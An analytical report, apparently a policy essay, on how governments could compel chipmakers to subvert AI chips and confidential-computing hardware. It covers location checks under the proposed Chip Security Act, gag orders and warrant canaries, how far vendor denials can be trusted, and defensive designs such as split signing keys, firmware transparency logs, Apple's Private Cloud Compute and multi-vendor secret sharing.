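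maximum distance = reply time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, and longer in practice because signals travel more slowly in optical fibre. Delays can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. A slow reply might just mean that the network was busy, so it is a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling.

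The server also has to know which chip replied. In the scheme in ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, the chip signs the server's message with a private key from its root of trust. (GeoComply sells location checks.) The server could then check the key against the vendor's certificates, as a customer does in attestation. If the location check ran in firmware, the vendor would sign that firmware too. The government would need only public keys, so a location check does not require escrow.

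A smuggler who extracted a chip's private key could put the key in an ordinary computer near the landmark server and send the chip to China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by small physical differences instead of stored keys. Their method recognised up to 100% of the GPUs in small tests, which is promising but far from showing that it would work on millions of chips.

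### The case for and against tracking

Supporters point to the scale of smuggling. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of controlled NVIDIA chips to China in three months, and argues that export officials cannot keep up. In May 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to a letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee. At a hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that smuggling was happening, Faisal reports.

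The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let officials approve more exports, since they could see where the chips went. It also says the checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The privacy claim is reasonable for the timing signal, which reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about what it is computing. It is less convincing for the June text as a whole, because a government record of who uses each chip is a modest form of surveillance.

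The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes requiring "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips and warns that they could damage trust in American products. SIA also signed a joint letter with CCIA and other trade groups asking Congress to have NIST and industry experts evaluate the technology first. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, however, describes a letter from companies that back the bill and reject the claim that it would hurt sales abroad.

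Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA was less doubtful about chip tracking in private than its trade association was in public. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, he said the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

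Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But NVIDIA already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that assesses location partly from signal delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible. It is unclear whether this approach would catch a skilled smuggler who tampers with the chip or its software, so the request for testing is reasonable.

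### China's complaint about the H20

The proposal has already affected foreign customers' trust. On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip NVIDIA had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also cited US lawmakers' call for tracking features on exported chips, according to Fortune (2025).

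The regulator published no technical findings, code samples or test results. A proposal to require tracking features in future chips is not evidence that the H20 had them. China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But outsiders could not fully disprove the allegation, because they cannot inspect NVIDIA's closed firmware.

NVIDIA denied it. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, which said that NVIDIA's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. Reber called Clipper a lesson in why such features are dangerous. He also distinguished hardware controls from software that a device's owner chooses to use, such as a service for finding a lost phone. How much a denial like NVIDIA's can prove depends on its wording and on what the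 law lets a vendor reveal.

That distinction has since become harder for NVIDIA to maintain. The Decoder reported that the company first presented its location tool as a way for data centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, says the company described this as a way to combat smuggling. Those customers must now use the software to keep NVIDIA's terms, but this does not show that the tool can shut a chip down or read its data.

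### Is a location check a backdoor?

A backdoor usually means a hidden way around a product's protection. A narrow location check is neither hidden nor a way around encryption, so the word does not fit. People who use it anyway have a point, because the feature serves a government and the chip's owner cannot refuse it. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a mandate would create an impression of growing US government control over American AI products, even though companies may have good commercial reasons to check locations themselves.

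The differences are clearer when one compares what each feature can do.

| Feature | What the government gains | Can it expose data? | Can it stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper's key escrow | The means to decrypt a user's calls | Yes | No |
| Narrow location check | A chip's approximate location | No | No |
| Licence to operate | Control over which chips may run | Not by itself | Yes |

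Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a bill under which an advanced GPU would need an operating licence before it could connect. An earlier Reuters article described his two aims as tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting. A chip that needs regular permission to run has a kill switch in practice, because the government or the vendor can withhold that permission.

A location check could also make secret orders easier to justify. In the 1977 telephone case, the US Supreme Court gave weight to the company's existing use of the surveillance devices for its own purposes. A chipmaker that already exchanged signed messages with its chips abroad would find it harder to argue that an order to send one more was burdensome. In Australia, an assistance notice can require only help that a company can already give, so building a capability widens what an agency can demand. The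 record of chips and their users would also help an agency that wanted firmware for one machine, although for a rented server the record might name only the cloud provider.

The opposing argument is that chipmakers already have the more dangerous power. NVIDIA can sign firmware for any of its GPUs whether or not they report their location, and a timing check does not help anyone decrypt memory. If the Commerce Department chose inspections instead, the law would add no technical channel. On balance, a narrow location check adds little to the risk that a state will secretly read a customer's data, but much more to the risk that a state will eventually decide who may use a chip, especially if the vendor can update the firmware that runs the check.

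### Licences, contracts and shares

When a government relies on informal pressure, no judge sees the request and the company can legally refuse, but it may lose something valuable if it does. The examples below show that the US government has such leverage over chipmakers, but not that it has used it to get a chipmaker to tamper with a product.

Export licences are probably the most powerful form of pressure. NVIDIA and AMD need them to sell advanced AI chips to China, and the Congressional Budget Office notes that the law contains no presumption of approval. The government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. In August, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales in China in return for licences, although no statute required the payment. Politicians can also use the companies' applications against them. On 19 November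 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export law to publish information about both companies' China licences.

Governments can also apply pressure through procurement. The US government bought Clipper phones to create a market for them, and the Pentagon reportedly tied contracts with Juniper to its use of Dual_EC_DRBG. The Juniper case is the closest of these examples to a security vendor weakening its product under commercial pressure.

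The US government also became a major shareholder in Intel in August 2025, when it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for a stake of just under 10%, mostly with grants it had already promised the company. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. The stake gives Intel's managers another reason to keep the government happy, but it does not give the government control of Intel's signing keys, because the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

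Officials can influence a company even where they have no formal role. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*, NVIDIA's board reinstated Huang in November 2026, after the espionage allegations about a person close to him, and said it had relied on input from senior levels of the US government to conclude that he posed no national security risk. A week later, the company made its location tool compulsory for some foreign customers, before any law required it. The bill in Congress gave NVIDIA an obvious reason to act, and there is no public evidence that an official demanded it.

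### Threats and requests

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president make companies accept government contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other work. The rules generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. A chipmaker could therefore argue that it does not sell firmware that exposes its customers, but the threat of an order might still persuade it to negotiate.

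The AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that refusing government demands can have serious consequences for a company. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and in 2026 designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

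That reasoning could apply to any chipmaker, since every vendor that signs firmware can change its product after delivery. A chipmaker that refused a request might lose defence business on the grounds that it had too much control over its own chips. It could claim retaliation, as Anthropic did, but this would be easier if it had refused publicly rather than privately.

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The reports describe a request rather than an order. The two companies' joint statement of 5 December said they had restricted access to their findings but did not announce a pause.

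The NSA had a plausible protective reason, because the companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that people still use. An agency could give a chipmaker an equally plausible reason for delaying a security update or sharing details of an unfixed flaw. If the chipmaker agreed, a court would have no order to review.

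## Gag orders, warrant canaries and vendors' denials

A vendor that has helped a government may stay silent because a gag order forbids it to speak, because the employees involved signed secrecy agreements, or because its leaders don't know what happened. Customers usually cannot tell which reason applies.

### Gag orders in the United States

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand some customer records without a judge's approval. As the Ninth Circuit's *In re National Security Letter* (2022) explains, these letters go to phone and internet companies and cover records such as names, addresses and billing data, but not the contents of messages. A senior FBI official can add a gag by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomacy.

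A judge can impose a gag under the Stored Communications Act if there is reason to believe that disclosure will cause harm, such as a suspect fleeing or destroying evidence. Orders and directives under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) require companies to keep the surveillance secret.

| | National security letter | Gag under the Stored Communications Act | FISA order or directive |
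|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the company may tell | People it needs in order to comply, its lawyer and anyone the FBI approves | Anyone the order allows | Title I has no list, though companies have used lawyers to challenge demands |
| How long it lasts | Until the investigation closes or reaches three years, unless the FBI finds that it is still needed | As long as the judge decides | No fixed end |
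| How a court reviews it | If the company objects, the government must go to court within 30 days | The company asks the court to cancel or change it | The secret FISA court, then its appeals court |

Anyone a company tells about a national security letter must also keep it secret, and the FBI can ask for the names of everyone the company told except its lawyers. The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 did not release companies from secrecy, because the old rules still apply to existing directives, according to the Congressional Research Service.

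Several of these rules fit chipmakers poorly. A firm that only sells chips probably falls outside both the national security letter law and the Stored Communications Act, and the FBI could not use a letter to demand a signing key from any company. Federal grand jury rules do not require a company that receives a subpoena to keep it secret, although prosecutors have sometimes persuaded judges to order silence under the All Writs Act. A chipmaker forced to surrender a key might therefore be free to tell its customers if the demand came in a criminal case, but not if it came under a Title I FISA order.

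### Recent limits on court-ordered gags

Technology companies have had some success against gags under the Stored Communications Act. In December 2023 a magistrate judge let prosecutors in one investigation attach a gag to any subpoena for user records they issued over the next year, if they decided that disclosure would cause harm. Prosecutors used the order to gag X (formerly Twitter). The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the order unlawful in 2025 (*In re: Sealed Case*) because the Act requires a court, not prosecutors, to assess the harm.

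The judges did not rule out every gag on future subpoenas or decide whether the order violated the First Amendment. X had already lost a constitutional challenge to a gag on a warrant for Donald Trump's account, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court denies X appeal challenging constitutionality of nondisclosure order* (2024).

Congress may go further. On 31 August 2026 the House passed the NDO Fairness Act, which would require notice to the person under investigation within 90 days, according to Rep. Fitzgerald's office (*Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives*, 2026). The House had passed the bill twice before, according to Reform Government Surveillance, a coalition that supports it (*RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act*, 2026). The bill still needs the Senate's approval. It would help cloud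 customers under criminal investigation but would not change secrecy under FISA.

### Britain, Australia and China

In Britain, a company needs the government's permission to reveal a capability notice, though a tribunal can relax the secrecy, as it did in Apple's case in November 2026. Australia punishes unauthorised disclosure of its requests and notices with up to five years in prison, but lets companies publish the total number they received over a period of at least six months. China's National Intelligence Law sets no end date for its duty of secrecy and provides no way to ask a court to lift it.

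### The challenge to national security letters

CREDO Mobile, a phone company, and Cloudflare, which helps websites handle traffic and block attacks, challenged five letters they received between 2011 and 2013. In 2013 a trial judge ruled that the gags violated the First Amendment. In 2015, while the case was on appeal, Congress changed the law to require the government to give specific facts to support its claim of harm. Previously, a court had to accept an official's certification of harm unless the official had acted in bad faith.

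The Ninth Circuit upheld the revised law in 2017. The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a restriction on speech to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. It found that the law met this test because officials must justify each gag order individually and companies can ask a court to review it.

The trial judge cancelled the gags on two of the letters because the government had not justified them, and the FBI partly lifted two others after closing the investigations. It did so only days before a March 2017 hearing, according to EFF, the digital rights group that represented both companies. CREDO therefore could not reveal a 2011 letter for about six years.

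### Approximate counts

Since 2014 the US government has let companies publish approximate numbers of national security letters and FISA orders, and Congress put the system into law in 2015. A company can report every six months in ranges of 1,000, 500 or 250, or once a year in ranges of 100. The lowest range always begins at zero. In an example from Twitter (2023), a company that receives three FISA orders and two letters in a year may say only that it received between 0 and 99.

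Twitter wanted to publish exact figures for the demands it received in the second half of 2013, including a zero for any type it had not received. The FBI refused, but was willing to let Twitter say that the demands affected only a tiny share of its users. It argued that if many companies published exact figures, foreign adversaries could work out which services were safe to use.

The Ninth Circuit accepted this argument in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), relying mainly on classified statements from FBI officials. Twitter's lawyer had passed a background check, but the government would not let him read the statements, saying he had no "need to know". EFF called the decision "a new low in judicial deference". The FBI's point is plausible, since a reported zero would reassure a spy. But outsiders cannot judge whether the harm justified the restriction, because the most important evidence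 is secret.

A chipmaker's customers would learn very little from these ranges. An email company with five orders may have exposed only a few accounts, while a chipmaker that surrendered one signing key could have exposed customers everywhere. The ranges also leave out criminal subpoenas, foreign notices and informal requests.

### Secrecy agreements and ignorance

Access to classified information in the United States requires the government's approval, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The standard agreement binds the signer for life unless the government releases them. Information normally stays classified for ten years, and officials can extend this to 25.

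An engineer who has signed such an agreement may be unable to tell a manager without clearance. The agreement binds the engineer, not the company, so the company may have nothing to challenge in court. Its spokesperson could then deny everything in good faith. At Yahoo and Crypto AG, even some senior people did not know about the secret work for intelligence agencies.

If a recruited employee or an outside hacker has subverted the product, management may not know. The company can then disclose the problem only if it finds it itself, as Juniper did in 2015.

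### The theory behind warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a regular statement that a company has received no secret orders. If the statement disappears, readers are supposed to infer that an order has arrived. The legal theory has five premises:

1. A company that has received no secret order may say so.
2. A gag forbids the company to reveal an order, but it does not require the company to keep repeating an old statement.
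3. Once an order arrives, the old statement is false.
4. The government can therefore keep the order hidden only by forcing the company to lie.
5. The First Amendment does not allow the government to do that.

The first and third premises are fairly safe. In support of the fifth, Wexler's *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (2014) points out that, outside advertising and other commercial speech, courts apply strict scrutiny even when the government compels a true statement. A compelled lie should therefore face at least as hard a test. An explanation reposted by beSpacific adds that its authors knew of no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech.

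But a restriction can survive strict scrutiny, as those on CREDO, Cloudflare and Twitter all did. Wexler suggests that the government would fail the test because it could let the company switch to approximate counts instead of lying. The Twitter ruling weakens this argument, because the switch would suggest that an order had arrived, and the judges agreed that the government may hide whether a company has received any.

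The second premise is the most doubtful. A company that tells customers in advance what its silence will mean is using silence to send a message, and a judge could treat this as breaking the gag. In *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries*, Schneier says he never believed the trick would work, because courts are rarely impressed by this sort of thing. The Australian ban he discusses applies only to certain warrants for journalists' data. It forbids people to reveal either that such a warrant exists or that it doesn't, so it covers the canary's original statement as well as its removal.

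No US court has ruled on whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a warrant canary that has become false. Just Security described Twitter's lawsuit as a request for permission to publish a canary, but the government never ordered Twitter to repeat a false statement, so the Ninth Circuit had no reason to decide the question.

### What a missing canary means

The storage company rsync.net has one of the oldest canaries. Every week it publishes a cryptographically signed statement, which includes recent headlines to show that it is not an old copy. The company warns that somebody could still force it to sign a false statement.

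In November 2013 Apple reported that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which then allowed the government to demand business records. In September 2014 readers noticed that this statement had disappeared. Wexler thinks this was probably a false alarm, caused by a change in the format of Apple's reports.

Reddit's case is stronger evidence of a secret order. Its report for 2014 said that it had never received a national security letter or a FISA order, and the next report, in March 2016, omitted that statement. When users asked about it, Reddit's chief executive said he had been advised not to say anything either way. Schneier (2016) drew attention to the removal in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*. But readers could not learn the type of any order or whose data it concerned.

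EFF and several partners started Canary Watch in 2015 to track warrant canaries. They saw canaries miss updates, change wording, disappear and return. They closed the project in 2016, partly because they could rarely tell what a change meant. Technically Private's *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you* says the most common reason for a missing canary is that somebody forgot to update it.

### A canary for a chipmaker

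A large chipmaker probably receives many ordinary legal demands, such as subpoenas for sales records, and some may be secret. A canary about orders in general could therefore disappear for reasons unrelated to the company's chips. A canary about particular acts would be more useful. For example, the company could state every month that it had never certified a key from outside a genuine chip or let anyone else use its firmware signing key.

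A warrant canary works only if the person who publishes it knows whether it is true. If the signing team had agreed to keep an operation secret, the communications department might go on publishing the canary in good faith. A canary that covers only orders would also not reveal an informal request. Even a monthly canary could give a state several weeks to copy a set of model weights before customers noticed.

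### What chipmakers say about governments

Apple, Google and Microsoft regularly publish figures on government demands for customers' data. A similar report from a chipmaker would not show whether it had helped a government subvert its products, because the company could truthfully report no demands for customer data in a year when it signed firmware for an intelligence agency.

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Arm all publish bulletins about flaws in their products, but their statements about governments are much less detailed. Intel has said it does not put backdoors in its products, and NVIDIA said the same about its GPUs in 2025. AMD's technical papers explain which attackers its protected virtual machines can resist, but they treat AMD itself as trusted. A denial from Arm would cover less than one from the others, because Arm designs processors for other companies to build, and those companies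 usually hold the keys.

### One denial, word by word

In response to the claim that the NSA had "enabled" Cavium's chips, Marvell issued a general denial, saying that it "does not implement 'backdoors' for any government".

"Does not" leaves out the past, when Cavium was a separate company. "Implement" suggests building something, which may not include approving someone else's code. Many people would not call false certificates or accidental flaws "backdoors". "For any government" covers every government, but perhaps not requests from a contractor or customer acting for one.

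| Act | Could the denial still be literally true? |
|---|---|
| Signing firmware that an agency wrote | Yes, if "implement" means writing the code |
| Certifying a false device key | Yes, because the product has not changed |
| Handing over a signing key | Yes, for the same reason |
| Telling a government about an unfixed flaw | Yes, if the flaw was accidental |
| Work by a subsidiary | Perhaps, if "Marvell" means only the parent company |
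| Sabotage by a recruited employee | Yes, if the company did not authorise it |

Marvell may not have intended these gaps, since short statements to journalists are rarely complete. But a customer who wants to rely on a denial should ask for one that addresses each act in the table, includes subsidiaries and contractors, covers past conduct, and explains how the company checked.

Many honest vendors could not sign such a statement without exceptions, because European and Chinese rules may require them to report unfixed flaws to the authorities. A vendor that lists these exceptions is more believable than one that claims never to share flaws with governments.

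### How much a denial should change a customer's mind

A denial is evidence only if an innocent vendor would be more likely to make it than a vendor that has helped a government or whose product somebody has subverted. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a compromised vendor would say this ÷ chance that an innocent vendor would say this)

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody has compromised a vendor's product for a government. Suppose also that an innocent vendor would issue a general denial 90% of the time, and that a compromised vendor would do so 80% of the time, because its spokespeople may not know the truth, may be protecting a secret or may have chosen their words carefully. A denial would then lower the customer's estimate only to about 4.5%.

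Now suppose the customer asks for the detailed denial. An innocent vendor's lawyers might allow it half the time, while a compromised vendor would make it only 10% of the time. The estimated chance that the vendor is compromised falls to about 1% if it agrees and rises to about 9% if it refuses.

These percentages are guesses, and different guesses would give different results. A refusal would mean much less from a company that never answers such questions. Even a detailed denial would mean little if the main worry were a recruited employee, unless the vendor had looked for one. Several executives repeating the same denial would add almost no evidence if they had all relied on the same internal report.

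## Designs that make secret compliance harder

Customers can learn little from a vendor's denials, so some engineers have tried to limit what a vendor can do. A design can prevent the vendor from complying with a secret order, make compliance depend on people outside the company, or make compliance visible to the public. The table matches the main designs to the acts a state might want from a vendor.

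| Design | Aim | Acts it hinders | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting device secrets | The vendor cannot comply | Handing over the secrets of chips already sold | The vendor can still certify a false key |
| Splitting signing keys | The vendor cannot comply alone | Signing malicious firmware, certifying false keys, handing over signing keys | The key holders may answer to one government |
| Logging firmware publicly | The vendor cannot comply unseen | Signing malicious firmware | Outsiders may be unable to read the code |
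| Requiring witnesses' signatures | The vendor cannot comply unseen | Signing malicious firmware, secret use of a surrendered key | The same gag order may bind the witnesses |
| Relying on two vendors | One vendor cannot comply alone | All five acts, if the state controls only one vendor | Both vendors may share a weakness |

### Deleting device secrets

A vendor cannot hand over a secret it does not have, so Flashbots prefers chips that create their own keys from electrical noise, in memory that outside equipment cannot write to. The chip could create its key after reaching the data centre, so that nobody who handled it earlier could have copied the key.

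The vendor could still certify a false key. A public list of certified chips would force it to publish an entry for the false chip, though outsiders might not realise that no such chip existed.

Deletion is also useless if someone has altered the circuit to make the chip's keys predictable, as in the trojan that Becker and colleagues built. Inspectors can look for alterations by comparing several chips, but Flashbots points out that this fails if every chip has the same alteration. Inspectors would then need a trustworthy copy of the design to compare the chips against, and factories' confidentiality agreements usually prevent chip designers from publishing the final layout.

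### Splitting signing keys

A vendor can divide a signing key among several holders so that no single holder can use it. In the simplest method, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one point is consistent with every possible key. More advanced methods let the holders produce a signature together without ever assembling the key.

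If everyone who holds a share of the signing key works for the vendor, a recruited employee cannot sign anything alone, but a legal order to the company applies to all of them. Giving shares to wholly owned foreign subsidiaries adds little protection, because a court could probably compel them through the parent company. Protecting against such an order would require giving the shares to independent organisations in different countries.

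Suppose organisations in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil each hold a share of the firmware signing key. If all three must sign, any one government could block an urgent security fix. If two are enough, two friendly governments could cooperate to get a backdoor signed. The holders also need to understand what they are signing, since someone who cannot read the firmware might unknowingly approve a backdoor.

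### Logging firmware publicly

A firmware transparency log is a public list of every release a vendor has approved. The operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. It works as follows:

1. The vendor adds the hash of each new release to the log.
2. The log's operator combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash, called the root, represents the whole list. The operator signs the root.
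3. The vendor sends out the firmware with a proof of inclusion, the few hashes needed to connect that release to the root.
4. The device recalculates the root and refuses the firmware if the result does not match.

For a log with four releases, A to D, the calculation is:

root = H(H(hash A, hash B), H(hash C, hash D))

The device computes release C's hash itself, so to check C it needs only the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. In a log with a million entries, the proof contains 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log begins with everything in yesterday's.

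A log operator acting under orders could show the target a separate log containing the malicious release. Apple forbids the website certificate logs it accepts from showing different people conflicting versions, but someone has to compare the versions to catch a violation.

Either the chip or the customer's software can reject unlogged firmware. If the customer's software does the checking, the attestation report has to identify the exact firmware. AMD's reports do not, because several releases can share a version number. A malicious release could therefore pass as the logged one. A check inside the chip avoids this problem if the vendor cannot replace the code that performs it.

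A release made for a single server would look suspicious in a public log, but dormant code in a release for every server would not, unless someone could read the code. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to rebuild the software of 115 TEE deployments from source code and compare the result with the official measurement. They succeeded with ten, and for three of those they needed private information from the developers. Of the 115 deployments, 88 lacked published source code, something published to compare the result with, or both. Only two of the 12 developers they interviewed considered reproducibility during development.

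Wilde and colleagues studied applications. Chip firmware is usually closed, so a log of it might show little more than that a file exists. The log entry would still be lasting evidence of what the vendor had approved, and researchers who had kept a copy of the file could examine it years later, as Checkoway and colleagues did with old versions of Juniper's software.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in June 2024, is the best-known system of this kind. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or another Apple device, and it originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log of measurements of all the software on these servers. A user's phone checks each server's certificate, confirms that the server's measurements match a logged release, and encrypts the request so that only servers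 that pass both checks can read it.

Apple promises to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update is available. A malicious release could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, although they could see the log entry immediately.

PCC also tries to prevent an attacker from singling out one user, an aim Apple calls non-targetability. The phone proves it is authorized with a single-use credential that does not identify its owner. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, then offers the phone a small group of them without knowing who is asking. If a state forced Apple to weaken one server, the state could not steer a chosen person's requests there. It would have to make Apple weaken much of the system, which more people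 would be likely to notice.

This protection is limited because a request may contain its sender's name. Apple says outsiders can check statistically whether the load balancer favours certain servers, but the security firm Trail of Bits thinks an attacker who controlled both the load balancer and a server could fake the statistics unless the auditors watched the network itself (*PCC*, 2024).

The log does not prevent Apple from certifying a false server, which could then falsely attest that it runs logged software. Trail of Bits considers PCC's guarantees limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

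Apple makes such a certificate hard to issue secretly. According to EY's audit, *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), members of three Apple teams must take part whenever Apple certifies new servers. The signing keys are in offline hardware security modules, and Apple's software checks that the modules have issued no other certificates. EY judged the controls effective for the year to April 2026. The controls should stop a single corrupt employee, but all three teams work for Apple, so one legal order could cover them all.

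A state might find it easier to have Apple sign an update that makes the target's iPhone skip the checks. The log covers only the servers' software, and in 2016 a court ordered Apple to make software for a single phone.

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's servers, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Any component that could leak users' data if someone compromised it must have its attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors. The two companies also wrote an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the protected virtual machines, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). DigiCert, a certificate company, provides independent attestation in addition to Google's, according to InfoQ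 (2026).

These measures help against a recruited employee or a government with power over only one of the companies. But Apple, Google, Intel, NVIDIA and DigiCert are all American, so the US government could try to compel any of them.

### Witnesses who sign first

A log exposes a malicious release only if someone checks it, and a state that controls the target's internet connection can stop the target from comparing logs. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, propose that a device accept nothing until other parties have signed it. They mention governments that coerce vendors into sending compromised updates to particular users.

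In the CoSi system, a vendor sends each new release to a large group of independent witnesses. Each witness makes whatever checks it can, records the release and signs it. CoSi combines the signatures into a single signature of about 100 bytes, which the device can check without an internet connection. The device refuses any release that too few witnesses have signed. In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds.

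CoSi would help even if a state had a copy of the vendor's key. The state would still need either the keys of enough witnesses or the signature of an honest witness, who would then have seen the malicious release. Witnesses could help without understanding the code. For example, they could refuse to sign two different files with the same version number, which would close the gap in AMD's attestation if AMD stopped reusing numbers.

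Witnesses could sign chip certificates too, but usually only the vendor knows whether a certificate belongs to a real chip. A witness in the vendor's country might also receive the same gag order and sign without telling anyone. Syta and colleagues' design lets a device require signatures from particular groups, so it could require witnesses in several countries. Ten witnesses under different governments may protect a customer better than a thousand under a single government, although a state would struggle to keep a thousand organisations quiet.

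### Two vendors under rival governments

Two vendors can vouch for the same machine, as they do for some parts of PCC on Google's servers. A state would then need both vendors' help to pass off a false machine as genuine. But if the customer's data is readable inside an Intel processor, malicious Intel firmware could copy it even if another vendor had also vouched for the machine.

Splitting the secret itself gives stronger protection. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the messaging service Signal does this with the keys that let users recover their accounts. The system divides each key among Intel chips at Microsoft, AMD chips at Google and Amazon's Nitro system, and an attacker has to break all three. The servers cost a quarter of a US cent per user per year. Signal had deployed only part of the system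 when the paper appeared, and all the companies involved are American.

Signal only has to store a key, but running a program on split data requires multi-party computation, in which each machine calculates with its own share and never sees the whole. In *CoVault*, De Viti, Sheff and colleagues (2025) combine this with TEEs from different vendors, in case someone has compromised a vendor or put a backdoor in its hardware. They estimate that continuously analysing epidemic data for 80 million people would take one pair of processor cores for every 30,000 people, or about 2,700 pairs. Running a large AI model this way would take far more computation, so model weights are much harder to protect by splitting than a stored key.

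A simple calculation shows what a second vendor can add. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of compromising each vendor in a given year, and the two risks are independent. The chance that it compromises both is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

The customer gets this benefit only by splitting the secret. If each machine had a full copy, the state would need to compromise only one, and the risk would rise to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%.

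Now suppose that 2 percentage points of each vendor's 5% come from a common cause that would compromise both at once. The remaining, separate risk is about 3.06% for each vendor, so the chance of losing both is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

That is more than eight times the first figure, even though neither vendor has become less secure. If every order or attack that succeeded against one vendor also succeeded against the other, the second vendor would add no protection and the risk would be 5%.

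Several things can compromise both vendors' chips at once. The same factory may make them, or both vendors may follow a flawed standard such as Dual_EC_DRBG. Their governments may be allies, as the United States and West Germany were when their intelligence agencies secretly owned Crypto AG. In 2025 researchers used the same regularity in memory encryption to break both Intel's and AMD's protection, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security, Fall To Physical Attacks*. Even AMD and China's Hygon are not fully independent, because Hygon's first server processors used a design licensed from AMD.

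*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that splits secrets among two Intel products and one from Hygon. The prototype regularly replaces the shares, which makes previously stolen ones useless, and removes machines whose vendor has reported a flaw. Intel is American and Hygon is Chinese, so neither country's government could easily give orders to both companies, and the two governments are unlikely to cooperate.

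But Xu and colleagues designed the system mainly to withstand hackers who find flaws, not compelled vendors. It relies on vendors to report weaknesses, and a vendor under a gag order would not report one it had been forced to create. The system's security also depends on who makes the chips. A group of 61 machines can tolerate 20 compromised ones, but if operators divided the group equally among the three products, about 40 machines would use Intel's two, so an order to Intel alone could expose everything.

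Even when two vendors are from rival countries, one government could compel its own vendor and attack the other vendor's product. For example, China could give Hygon an order and exploit an Intel flaw that a Chinese server maker had reported under the two-day rule.

### Checking AI agreements between rival states

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models and to check compliance using the chips that train them. China would have to trust reports from NVIDIA chips, even though Washington might order NVIDIA to change the chips' firmware.

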